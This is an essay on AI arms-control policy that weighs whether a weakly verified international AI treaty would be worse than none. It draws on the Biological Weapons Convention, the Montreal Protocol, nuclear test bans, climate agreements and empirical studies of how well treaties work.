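The safeguards proposed for the strongest states all leave gaps, so a treaty might restrain some members and not others. Some opponents argue that this would be more dangerous than no treaty. They say that careful governments and companies would keep their promises and fall behind ruthless ones that broke theirs without being caught in time. The least scrupulous would then end up with the most powerful AI.

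The critics direct this argument at Yudkowsky, but he also thinks a ban has to work everywhere. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too, and that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay the outcome slightly. A treaty that only careful countries kept would therefore fail by his standard as well, and the dispute is over whether it would also do harm.

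### Who keeps a costly promise?

A treaty works through national law, so the United States would have to stop the research at all its companies, including the least cautious. The critics fear that the most cautious American laboratory would stop while others carried on, which is a good objection to a voluntary pledge but not to a treaty. Yudkowsky also points out that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. A treaty that put the chips under supervision would prevent that.

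The objection is stronger between states. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that rivals would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. An American government that broke a treaty would face pressure from courts, journalists and voters, many of whom want a slowdown anyway. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. China's leaders would face much less of this pressure.

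Democracies break promises too. McBride and Thierer write that nations cheat when they see a threat to their security or prosperity. They also note that China declined to sign a non-binding document on military AI, but this doesn't suggest that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat, because a government with that plan would have had little reason to refuse a document that could not bind it. If an AI treaty took effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, the United States would not be bound while China stayed out. It would end up complying alone only if China joined, cheated and escaped notice.

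China's government, for its part, sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The terms of a treaty could deepen this distrust. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If China signed such unequal terms under pressure, it would have more reason to cheat than under equal ones, whatever the character of its government.

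### The Biological Weapons Convention

The critics' main historical evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They had nine months to destroy any they already held. The convention has no inspectors, which governments accepted largely because they thought germ weapons had little military value.

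A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has used this procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States of running illegal laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. Its laboratories turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed up to 60,000 people at its height, perhaps half of them in Biopreparat. South Africa and Iraq, which had also signed the convention, ran smaller programmes in the 1980s.

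Western governments had early clues. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States raised the matter in 1980 and from 1984 formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. But no senior insider revealed the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. After Yeltsin's admission in 1992, Russia agreed to let foreign experts visit but never opened its military laboratories to them. The United States has accused Russia in recent compliance reports of still having an offensive programme.

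This history supports the critics on two points. A ruthless state signed a treaty and cheated while careful states complied, and those states took more than a decade to learn the extent of the cheating.

### Did the convention do harm?

The Biological Weapons Convention did harm only if it made somebody behave worse or prepare less well. The United States would probably have had no germ weapons even without it. Richard Nixon had renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before the convention existed, and the army was already destroying its stocks. American officials thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

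The convention probably did not cause the Soviet build-up either. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and expanded in the 1970s partly because scientists had warned the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections in both countries might have corrected that belief, but having no treaty was unlikely to.

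It is more plausible that the convention made Western governments less watchful. American spending on defences against germ weapons was low in the 1970s and rose several-fold in the 1980s as suspicion grew. But Nixon's decision and the general belief that such weapons were useless could explain the low spending just as well.

The convention also did some good. It made the Sverdlovsk outbreak evidence of a breach, when it would otherwise have been an accident at a lawful plant. It gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand an end to the programme, and gave Yeltsin a legal reason to order one. On balance, the convention seems to have failed to prevent cheating but done little to encourage it.

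The Soviet Union gained very little from its secret weapons, since it could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having, and its rivals still had nuclear arms. But a state that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might gain a decisive advantage, so the Soviet case is less reassuring for AI.

### The verification protocol of 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the chairman's draft ran to about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, admit inspectors for randomly chosen visits, and accept short-notice investigations of suspected breaches.

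The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. American officials thought a flawed verification system would be worse than none, because inspections were unlikely to catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defence programmes. The other governments decided not to continue without the United States. More than fifty years after the convention took effect, it still has no inspectors.

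The American officials were probably right about determined cheats, because staff at a vaccine factory can hide or destroy evidence much faster than staff at a nuclear plant can. But even a limited right of entry might have been useful after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which the Soviet government falsely blamed on contaminated meat for 13 years. Declarations would also have given inspectors something to compare with reports from defectors.

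The protocol might have constrained the United States too. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government considered this lawful defensive work, but other countries had no way to check, and American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia if it had built such a factory.

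### How far could a cheat get with AI?

Large computing sites are harder to disguise than bioweapons laboratories. Biopreparat could pass for a drug company because both use fermenters, and a small amount of anthrax is enough to start a production line. Satellites can probably detect a cluster of 10,000 H100s unless someone hides it. Defenders of a treaty use this point to answer the claim that cheating would go undetected, and they are right about the largest clusters.

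The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers. If each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, a programme with tens of thousands of staff would almost certainly be exposed. Yet no senior scientist from Biopreparat reached the West with the story until 1989. Fear, loyalty and closed borders can evidently keep the chance far below 1 percent, and people who see their colleagues stay silent are more likely to stay silent themselves. Most of the staff also knew only their own part of the work. An AI agreement with China therefore could not rely mainly on whistleblowers, even if it offered them asylum.

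Defenders of a treaty also reply that a country that cheated would need years to succeed. North Korea tested its first bomb 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty accounts for only part of that delay. One defense of an AI treaty is that China would take at least a decade to overtake an American industry that had stopped. Current estimates of the American lead do not support this. They range from about six months over the nearest Chinese company to Trump's figure of at least a year. If the United States stopped and China raced openly, China could draw level within a year or so. It would probably move ahead more slowly after that, because Chinese companies would no longer have better American models to learn from and would have far fewer chips than American companies have now.

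However, a country that had signed a treaty could not race openly. It would have to train on hidden chips, which takes much longer. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about eight months on 100,000 H100s and six years on 10,000. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the owner of the smaller cluster would do best to wait about 21 months for better methods and then train for about 11, finishing after 32 months. Restrictions on research and the many experiments that come before a large run would lengthen this. A cheating country with a very large hidden cluster might therefore overtake a leader that had halted within a year or two, while one with a modest cluster would probably need three years or more. Expecting a decade's delay seems too optimistic unless inspectors can also keep algorithms from improving.

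Russia would start much further behind than China, although some critics worry about it more. It has excellent mathematicians but few AI chips and no company near the frontier.

Getting ahead gives a cheat power only if it can control what it builds. Manheim says breaking a treaty would bring tremendous gains if the resulting AI broadly shares human values. If it doesn't, the cheat loses along with everyone else. The critics concede that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably be a catastrophe no matter who built it, but add that governments act on what they expect to gain. That is a good reason to expect cheating, but a weaker reason to think cheating would leave the world worse off than an open race, because an open race has more developers and many more chips, and could reach the same catastrophe sooner.

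### False confidence

A weak agreement can also make people feel safer than they are. Governments might then spend less on intelligence, on defences against AI-assisted attacks, and on research into making AI controllable. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, and their inspections made Iraq look more trustworthy than it was.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries a similar risk, although it is a domestic arrangement. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a writer whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, and those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable by law. In the accord, the companies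 state what they "believe" they "should" do, which nobody could show to be false, and they keep their commercial incentives to continue developing more advanced AI. The White House has since set deadlines for outside audits, so the accord may gain substance.

False confidence does harm only if somebody believes in the agreement. Few American politicians seem likely to trust a Chinese promise too much. CBS News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, they had better be American. Politicians with these views would not cut the intelligence budget because China had signed a treaty. Voters are more likely to lower their guard after a treaty is signed, and so are allied governments that leave the monitoring to Washington.

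Too little confidence can also ruin an agreement, even one that everybody is keeping. Wagman observes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too. If verification is poor, an honest government may wrongly suspect cheating and start a secret programme as insurance, as the scientists at Biopreparat thought the Americans had done. The race would then resume with less outside scrutiny than before. But the same suspicion makes a government less likely to keep complying for years while its rival cheats.

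### Methods that are harder to monitor

A limit on one activity encourages people to look for another that achieves the same thing. The 1963 test ban stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so they moved their tests underground, where they were harder to detect. Each country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty was still worth having because it ended most of the radioactive fallout.

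The critics expect limits on AI chips to have the same effect. They think the only certain result of a treaty would be a wave of new training methods that inspectors cannot monitor. A country like Russia could, for example, spread its training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers in many places. With today's methods, it could exceed the treaty's limit quite easily this way, but it could not train a frontier model. Suppose an ordinary server manages 10¹³ useful operations a second, a fiftieth of what an H100 does. Then 50,000 servers would match 1,000 H100s. They could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, but a run of 10²⁷ would take them 63 years. Slow connections between the sites would make both runs considerably longer. At 500 watts each, the servers would use about 25 megawatts, compared with about one for the H100s.

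The greater danger is that a treaty would give cheats an incentive to develop better methods. American export controls have already had a similar effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the controls, and its engineers redesigned their software to compensate. They then published much of what they had learned.

However, every AI company already has good reason to cut its computing costs, so this research goes on without a treaty. If a treaty reduced the number of people doing it and stopped them from publishing, progress could slow even though the remaining researchers had a stronger motive. The critics' objection would apply much more strongly to a treaty that limited chips but not research. If such a treaty collapsed, developers would have more efficient methods and a large stock of idle chips to use them on, and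 AI could advance very suddenly.

### How likely does one-sided compliance have to be?

These dangers have to be set against the good the treaty does when it works. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30 percent without a treaty, 15 percent with a treaty that everybody keeps, and 40 percent with one that only careful states keep. If *q* is the chance of one-sided compliance, the overall risk with a treaty, in percent, is

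15(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 15 + 25*q*.

This is above 30 when *q* is above 0.6, so the treaty does harm only if one-sided compliance is more than 60 percent likely. If *N* is the risk with no treaty, *A* the risk when all keep it and *O* the risk when only the careful do, the general condition is

*q* > (*N* − *A*) / (*O* − *A*).

| Risk with no treaty | Risk if all keep it | Risk if only the careful keep it | Treaty does harm if one-sided compliance is likelier than |
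|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 71% |
| 30% | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 15% | 60% | 33% |
| 30% | 15% | 32% | 88% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% or less | It never does harm |

All these risk figures are invented, and experts' estimates are not much firmer. *We're all going to die?*, by the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), lists some that circulated in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at 20 percent and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Gunitsky calls these subjective confidence levels, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. The disagreement matters less for this question than one might expect, because halving all three risks, as in the second row, leaves the answer at 60 percent.

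Shallow limits don't necessarily make a treaty more dangerous either. If a treaty delivered a third of the benefit when every state complied, and did a third of the damage when only careful states did, the risk would be 30 percent without the treaty, 25 percent with full compliance, and about 33 percent if only careful states complied. The answer would again be 60 percent. The treaty in the fourth row is worse, because careful states give up as much as before but the world gains little even if everyone complies.

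The result depends most on how much one-sided compliance adds to the risk. A secret project would have no outside scrutiny and might neglect safety, which could raise the risk to 40 percent or higher. But the cheat would start behind, with fewer chips, and the careful states would have more time to work on safety. If that brought the risk below 30 percent, even a treaty that one side broke would be better than none. People who think nobody can yet control a superintelligence should lean towards the lower figure, since for them when it is built matters more than who builds it. People who think the builder could control it should worry more about who that is.

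Detection changes the answer as well. Suppose careful states had an 80 percent chance of discovering the breach early enough to resume their own work without having lost anything. The risk under one-sided compliance would fall to

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 percent,

and the treaty would do harm only if one-sided compliance were more than 88 percent likely. A short notice period for leaving would help here, even though it makes an agreement easier to abandon.

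The calculation leaves out the possibility that everybody cheats, which would presumably return the risk to 30 percent. Including it, the treaty raises the risk whenever one-sided compliance is more than one and a half times as likely as full compliance. For example, if the chances are 40 percent for one-sided compliance, 20 percent for full compliance and 40 percent for none, the overall risk is 31 percent, slightly worse than with no treaty. If full compliance and universal cheating are each 30 percent likely instead, the overall risk is 29.5 percent, slightly better than with no treaty.

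It also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, whereas the critics think a superintelligence in the hands of a cruel dictator could be worse than extinction. One reply uses the example of a treaty that raises the chance of such a tyranny by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance of an equally terrible future under uncontrolled AI by 5 points. That treaty would clearly be worthwhile. If uncontrolled AI brought only extinction, the treaty would do more harm than good only if the tyranny were more than five times as bad as extinction, which some of the critics might well believe.

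For a treaty without inspectors, like the Biological Weapons Convention, a pessimist could reasonably put the chance that one side complies while the other cheats above 60 percent. An estimate that high is much harder to justify if American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's data centres and track new chips from the factory. The cheating country would have to hide a large cluster of older chips and keep its staff quiet for months or years, while the other side stayed confident enough not to resume its own work.

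## Have weak agreements grown stronger, or blocked better ones?

The calculation of when a treaty does harm assumes that its terms never change, but governments can tighten a weak agreement later. They can also leave it alone for decades, as they have left the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors. Past agreements have had both of the effects that people predict for a modest agreement on AI. Those who favour it as a first step expect stronger limits to follow, while others fear it would satisfy the public and remove the pressure for a better one.

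### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported abnormally low ozone over Antarctica. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. This was too little. Even if every country had complied, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have gone on rising. The members then tightened the limits twice in five years:

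| Meeting | CFCs in industrial countries | Halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 | No increase after 1992 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 | None by 1994 |

Developing countries had until 2010, and a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, were exempt for longer. Countries have now phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

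Substitutes made the deeper cuts affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis that called for the United States to act alone. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators by letter that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and worldwide limits would keep competitors from undercutting it with the older, cheaper chemicals. The weak 1987 limits helped bring those replacements to market, because companies had little reason to invest in a more expensive chemical until they knew that governments would restrict the cheap one.

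The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Members later extended the ban to exports and to goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A company therefore gained little by moving its factory to a non-member. Nordhaus's climate club would use tariffs for a similar purpose.

India and China refused to sign in 1987, since they wanted cheap refrigerators for their people and had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the agreement. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

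The protocol was also easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work. Two thirds of the members can vote to speed up the cuts in any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. In practice they have decided by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The members agreed to one in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

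The substitutes probably mattered most, because governments would hardly have given up refrigeration for the other three features. They also complicate the claim that the protocol was shallow. The cuts agreed in 1987 may have been shallow, but a complete phase-out within nine years went far beyond what producers had been planning, even if deep cuts had become fairly cheap by then.

Members were slow to catch some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The breach delayed the recovery of the ozone layer slightly, but six years of undetected AI training could do far more damage.

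### The test ban

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, Washington wanted seven, and the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept. In August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

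Testing continued at a slightly faster pace. The table includes every test by each country, up to the last US test in 1992 and the last Soviet test in 1990.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Average per year | Tests from 1964 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 350 | 19 | About 680 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | About 220 | 15 | About 495 | 18 |

The earlier averages include almost three years, from late 1958 to 1961, when neither country tested, so the treaty probably didn't cause the small increase. But it clearly didn't slow the development of new weapons. Radioactive fallout did decline sharply, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

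A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate, partly because of the partial treaty itself. To win over the military chiefs and the Senate, John F. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which gave the weapons laboratories a secure future. Most of the public pressure for a ban had come from fear of fallout. American support had risen from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957, as people learned of radioactive strontium in milk. Once the tests moved underground, most people stopped worrying about them.

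The treaty was also hard to strengthen. In 1991 most members wanted to work on turning it into a complete ban, but the United States and Britain were opposed, and they and the Soviet Union each had a veto over amendments. A separate treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it didn't take effect until 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them are missing, including the United States, China and India. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of sensors already listens for explosions, but on-site inspections cannot begin until all 44 have ratified. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven countries, provided they accounted for two thirds of the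 world's use of the chemicals. When it took effect in 1989 its members accounted for 82 percent of CFC use, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

The partial ban may not have blocked a complete one in 1963. Even if the two governments had settled on five inspections, they still had to agree on how to conduct them, and the treaty might well have fallen short of the two thirds it needed in the Senate. The realistic alternative that summer was probably no treaty. The partial ban did its harm later, when seismologists had become much better at detecting underground tests but few voters were still demanding a ban.

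The same could happen with an AI agreement that limited training in large declared data centres but left out research by existing AI models because monitoring that research would be too intrusive. The public might then believe that governments had dealt with the danger.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators went from binding targets to voluntary ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to about 5 percent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* gives this as a prominent example of how an agreement can fail at ratification. Canada ratified but withdrew in 2012, when its emissions were far above its target.

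The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, although some did so by buying credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine met theirs easily because Soviet industry had collapsed before the protocol existed, leaving their emissions far below 1990 levels. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets had reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 percent. But when they counted the emissions from making imported goods, they found no reduction, because those countries were importing more from places without targets. Global emissions rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010.

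Governments tried to negotiate a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a target of its own choosing and is expected to offer a more ambitious one every five years, but it does not have to meet them. More than 190 countries have joined, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that this freedom brought in more countries than Kyoto's negotiated targets could. The article also notes that some governments promise too little, others promise more than they can deliver, and few want to criticise anyone else's record because their own may be no better.

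When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, their policies and pledges implied about 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Emissions were still rising. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, partly because of German and Chinese subsidies that began before 2015.

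The Paris Agreement probably didn't block a stronger treaty, since the attempt to get one had already failed. Climate pledges can also do some good even when many countries fall short, because every tonne of carbon not emitted helps a little. But with AI, nine countries that keep ambitious pledges may gain almost nothing if a tenth builds an uncontrollable system.

### Evidence from many treaties

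These three agreements are famous and may not be typical. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that quantified the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. They screened 24,096 records, found 224 such studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm.

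Hoffman and colleagues also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference, but treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. According to an interview in Nautilus, they defined an enforcement mechanism as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such a mechanism.

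That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The synthesis covered 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding rests on two environmental treaties. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the study cannot show whether enforcement would help an arms control agreement, let alone an AI agreement.

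According to Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. This fits the theory of repeated dealings, because a country harmed by a trade violation can raise its own tariffs in response, even if the treaty has no enforcement clause.

To compare treaties' effects on subjects as different as child labour, fish stocks and tariffs, Hoffman and colleagues converted every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how confident one can be that an effect is not zero. A tiny effect in a large dataset can score higher than a big effect in a small one, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a treaty achieved. A treaty that showed no effect may also have had one that nobody measured well.

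The timing of treaties' effects is the most puzzling result. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that studies found the largest effects when a country signed, much smaller ones when it ratified, and none when the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. A government may also change its policy first and sign because it has done so.

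### Do treaties change states or attract the willing?

If states mainly join treaties they already intend to keep, members will behave better than outsiders even when the treaty has no effect. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries have already decided to stop a harmful practice, and all 60 join a treaty against it. A researcher would find that every member had stopped and none of the other 40 countries had. The treaty would look like a complete success, even though it hadn't changed any country's behavior.

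In one real case of this kind, Simmons found that governments that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the countries that made the promise were those already likely to keep it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can attract willing states and then hold them to the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. It also disputes von Stein's statistics and finds that the selection of willing states explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much each effect matters in any particular treaty.

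Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful if the countries with the worst problems are the ones that join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, with increases in child labour among its apparent effects. But nearly every country joined within a few years, so researchers had hardly any non-members to compare with members.

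In 2002, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway offered a different explanation for such results. She examined the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on matters such as torture, genocide and fair trials, and found that ratifying a treaty often went with a worse record than otherwise expected. She suggested that governments could win praise for ratifying, which eased the pressure on them to change, and that hardly anyone checked what they did next. If she is right, a weak treaty can take the place of real reform.

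Other lawyers, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, replied that a country may become more open after joining, so investigators hear about more of its abuses. Later studies with different data and methods found that human rights improved after ratification. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, also doubt those results, because the improvements may reflect long-term trends rather than the effects of treaties. After decades of research, scholars still disagree about whether these treaties help.

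The same problems would make an early AI agreement hard to judge. If its members were countries without frontier AI companies, a perfect compliance record would be no evidence that the United States or China would comply. If both countries joined and admitted inspectors, known violations would probably increase, and opponents would say that the agreement had made things worse.

### Start with a few countries or with many?

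Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that many international organisations have good reason to start small and grow. In their model, members set one policy for everyone by majority vote. Suppose eleven countries differ in how willing they are to cut pollution. If all eleven join, they choose the level that the sixth most willing country prefers. If only the five most willing join, they choose the level that the third prefers, which is much stricter. The five can then admit other countries as those become more willing, without weakening the rules.

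Gilligan replies that this trade-off between breadth and depth appears only if every member must adopt the same policy, and many treaties don't require that. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time, and Kyoto set a separate target for each industrial country. In Gilligan's model, one country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In the example below, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a more reluctant fifth would emit 2.

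| | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing countries | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.46 | 2.18 |

The reluctant country cuts its pollution by only a third, but the three willing countries value that enough to make much deeper cuts in exchange, so the larger treaty is also stricter. However, the reluctant country would be better off left out, since it could then benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that if any invited country refuses, there is no treaty and the bargaining continues, but real treaties seldom require everyone to join.

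Some evidence supports Gilligan's view that large agreements need not be shallow. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, a study of more than 200 environmental treaties, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) found that precise obligations put countries off, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance attracted them. Other evidence favours starting small. In the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have less effect. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off holds for a group of countries' first trade agreement but expect it to disappear in later ones, which suggests a way to reconcile the two views. A model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*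 shows that a small coalition can grow over time, and contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that don't.

Gilligan's result applies to only part of an AI agreement. Pollution from different countries adds up, so a lenient limit for one country does limited damage. But if the danger comes from the most advanced AI system, the most lenient limit determines how safe everyone is. A country allowed to train with ten times as much computing power as the rest could build that system. The training limit therefore has to be the same everywhere. Governments could still vary what each country pays for inspections, how many chips it keeps and how soon it must register them.

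For the same reason, a small first group makes sense for AI only if it includes the countries that could build such a system. On current estimates, the United States and China are enough to start with. An agreement among twenty countries without frontier companies would be much less useful, even though it would be larger.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that the partial test ban lacked:

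| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Partial test ban | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single member can block tighter limits | Yes | No | Not in the MIRI draft, where either great power can |
| Producers can sell something else instead | Yes | No | Partly |
| Staying outside is costly | Yes | No | Yes, while few countries make advanced chips |
| The public can see that the problem remains | Yes | No, the fallout had gone | Doubtful |

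AI companies could reduce their losses from a limit by continuing to sell existing models and building specialised ones for medicine or engineering. But while substitutes for CFCs cooled refrigerators about as well as CFCs did, nothing else would give a government the military and economic lead that it might hope to get from superintelligence. A partial limit on AI is therefore less likely than one on CFCs to make the next limit easier to accept.

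Governments would also find it harder to agree on evidence of danger from AI. Instruments on the ground and in satellites measured the ozone layer, and anyone could compare the readings from year to year. AI has no equivalent measurement. A serious accident might persuade governments of the danger, but years without one could reassure them, even if the systems were becoming more dangerous.

Speed is the biggest difference. The meeting in London came 33 months after the one in Montreal, and Copenhagen came 62 months after. In the meantime a limit on CFCs stayed just as strict, because a tonne of CFCs did the same harm in 1990 as in 1987. But if algorithms improve at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow far more capable models by the time of each review:

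| Time after signing | Training compute needed today for the best model then allowed |
|---|---|
| 33 months | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 62 months | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

After 33 months, the members would have to cut the limit to a twentieth of its original level just to get back to where they started. The 33 months between Montreal and London is also nearly five times as long as the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months.

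A weak AI agreement could still be strengthened quickly if its members had already built what a stronger one needs. Inspectors who check that companies have announced their large training runs could later check that those runs have been cancelled, and a register of chips is useful whatever the limit is. A schedule of automatic cuts would tighten the agreement even if the members were deadlocked. A statement of principles such as the Shenzhen understanding provides none of this, so governments that wanted to strengthen it would have to start almost from nothing.

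## If no good agreement is available, should states take the least bad one?

The AI agreements that governments discussed in late 2026 looked more like statements of principle than like the MIRI draft. People who want to sign one anyway usually argue that something must be done about AI, and this is the best agreement on offer, so states should take it. In 1988 the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* mocked a cruder version of this argument, which its civil servants call politicians' logic: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it.

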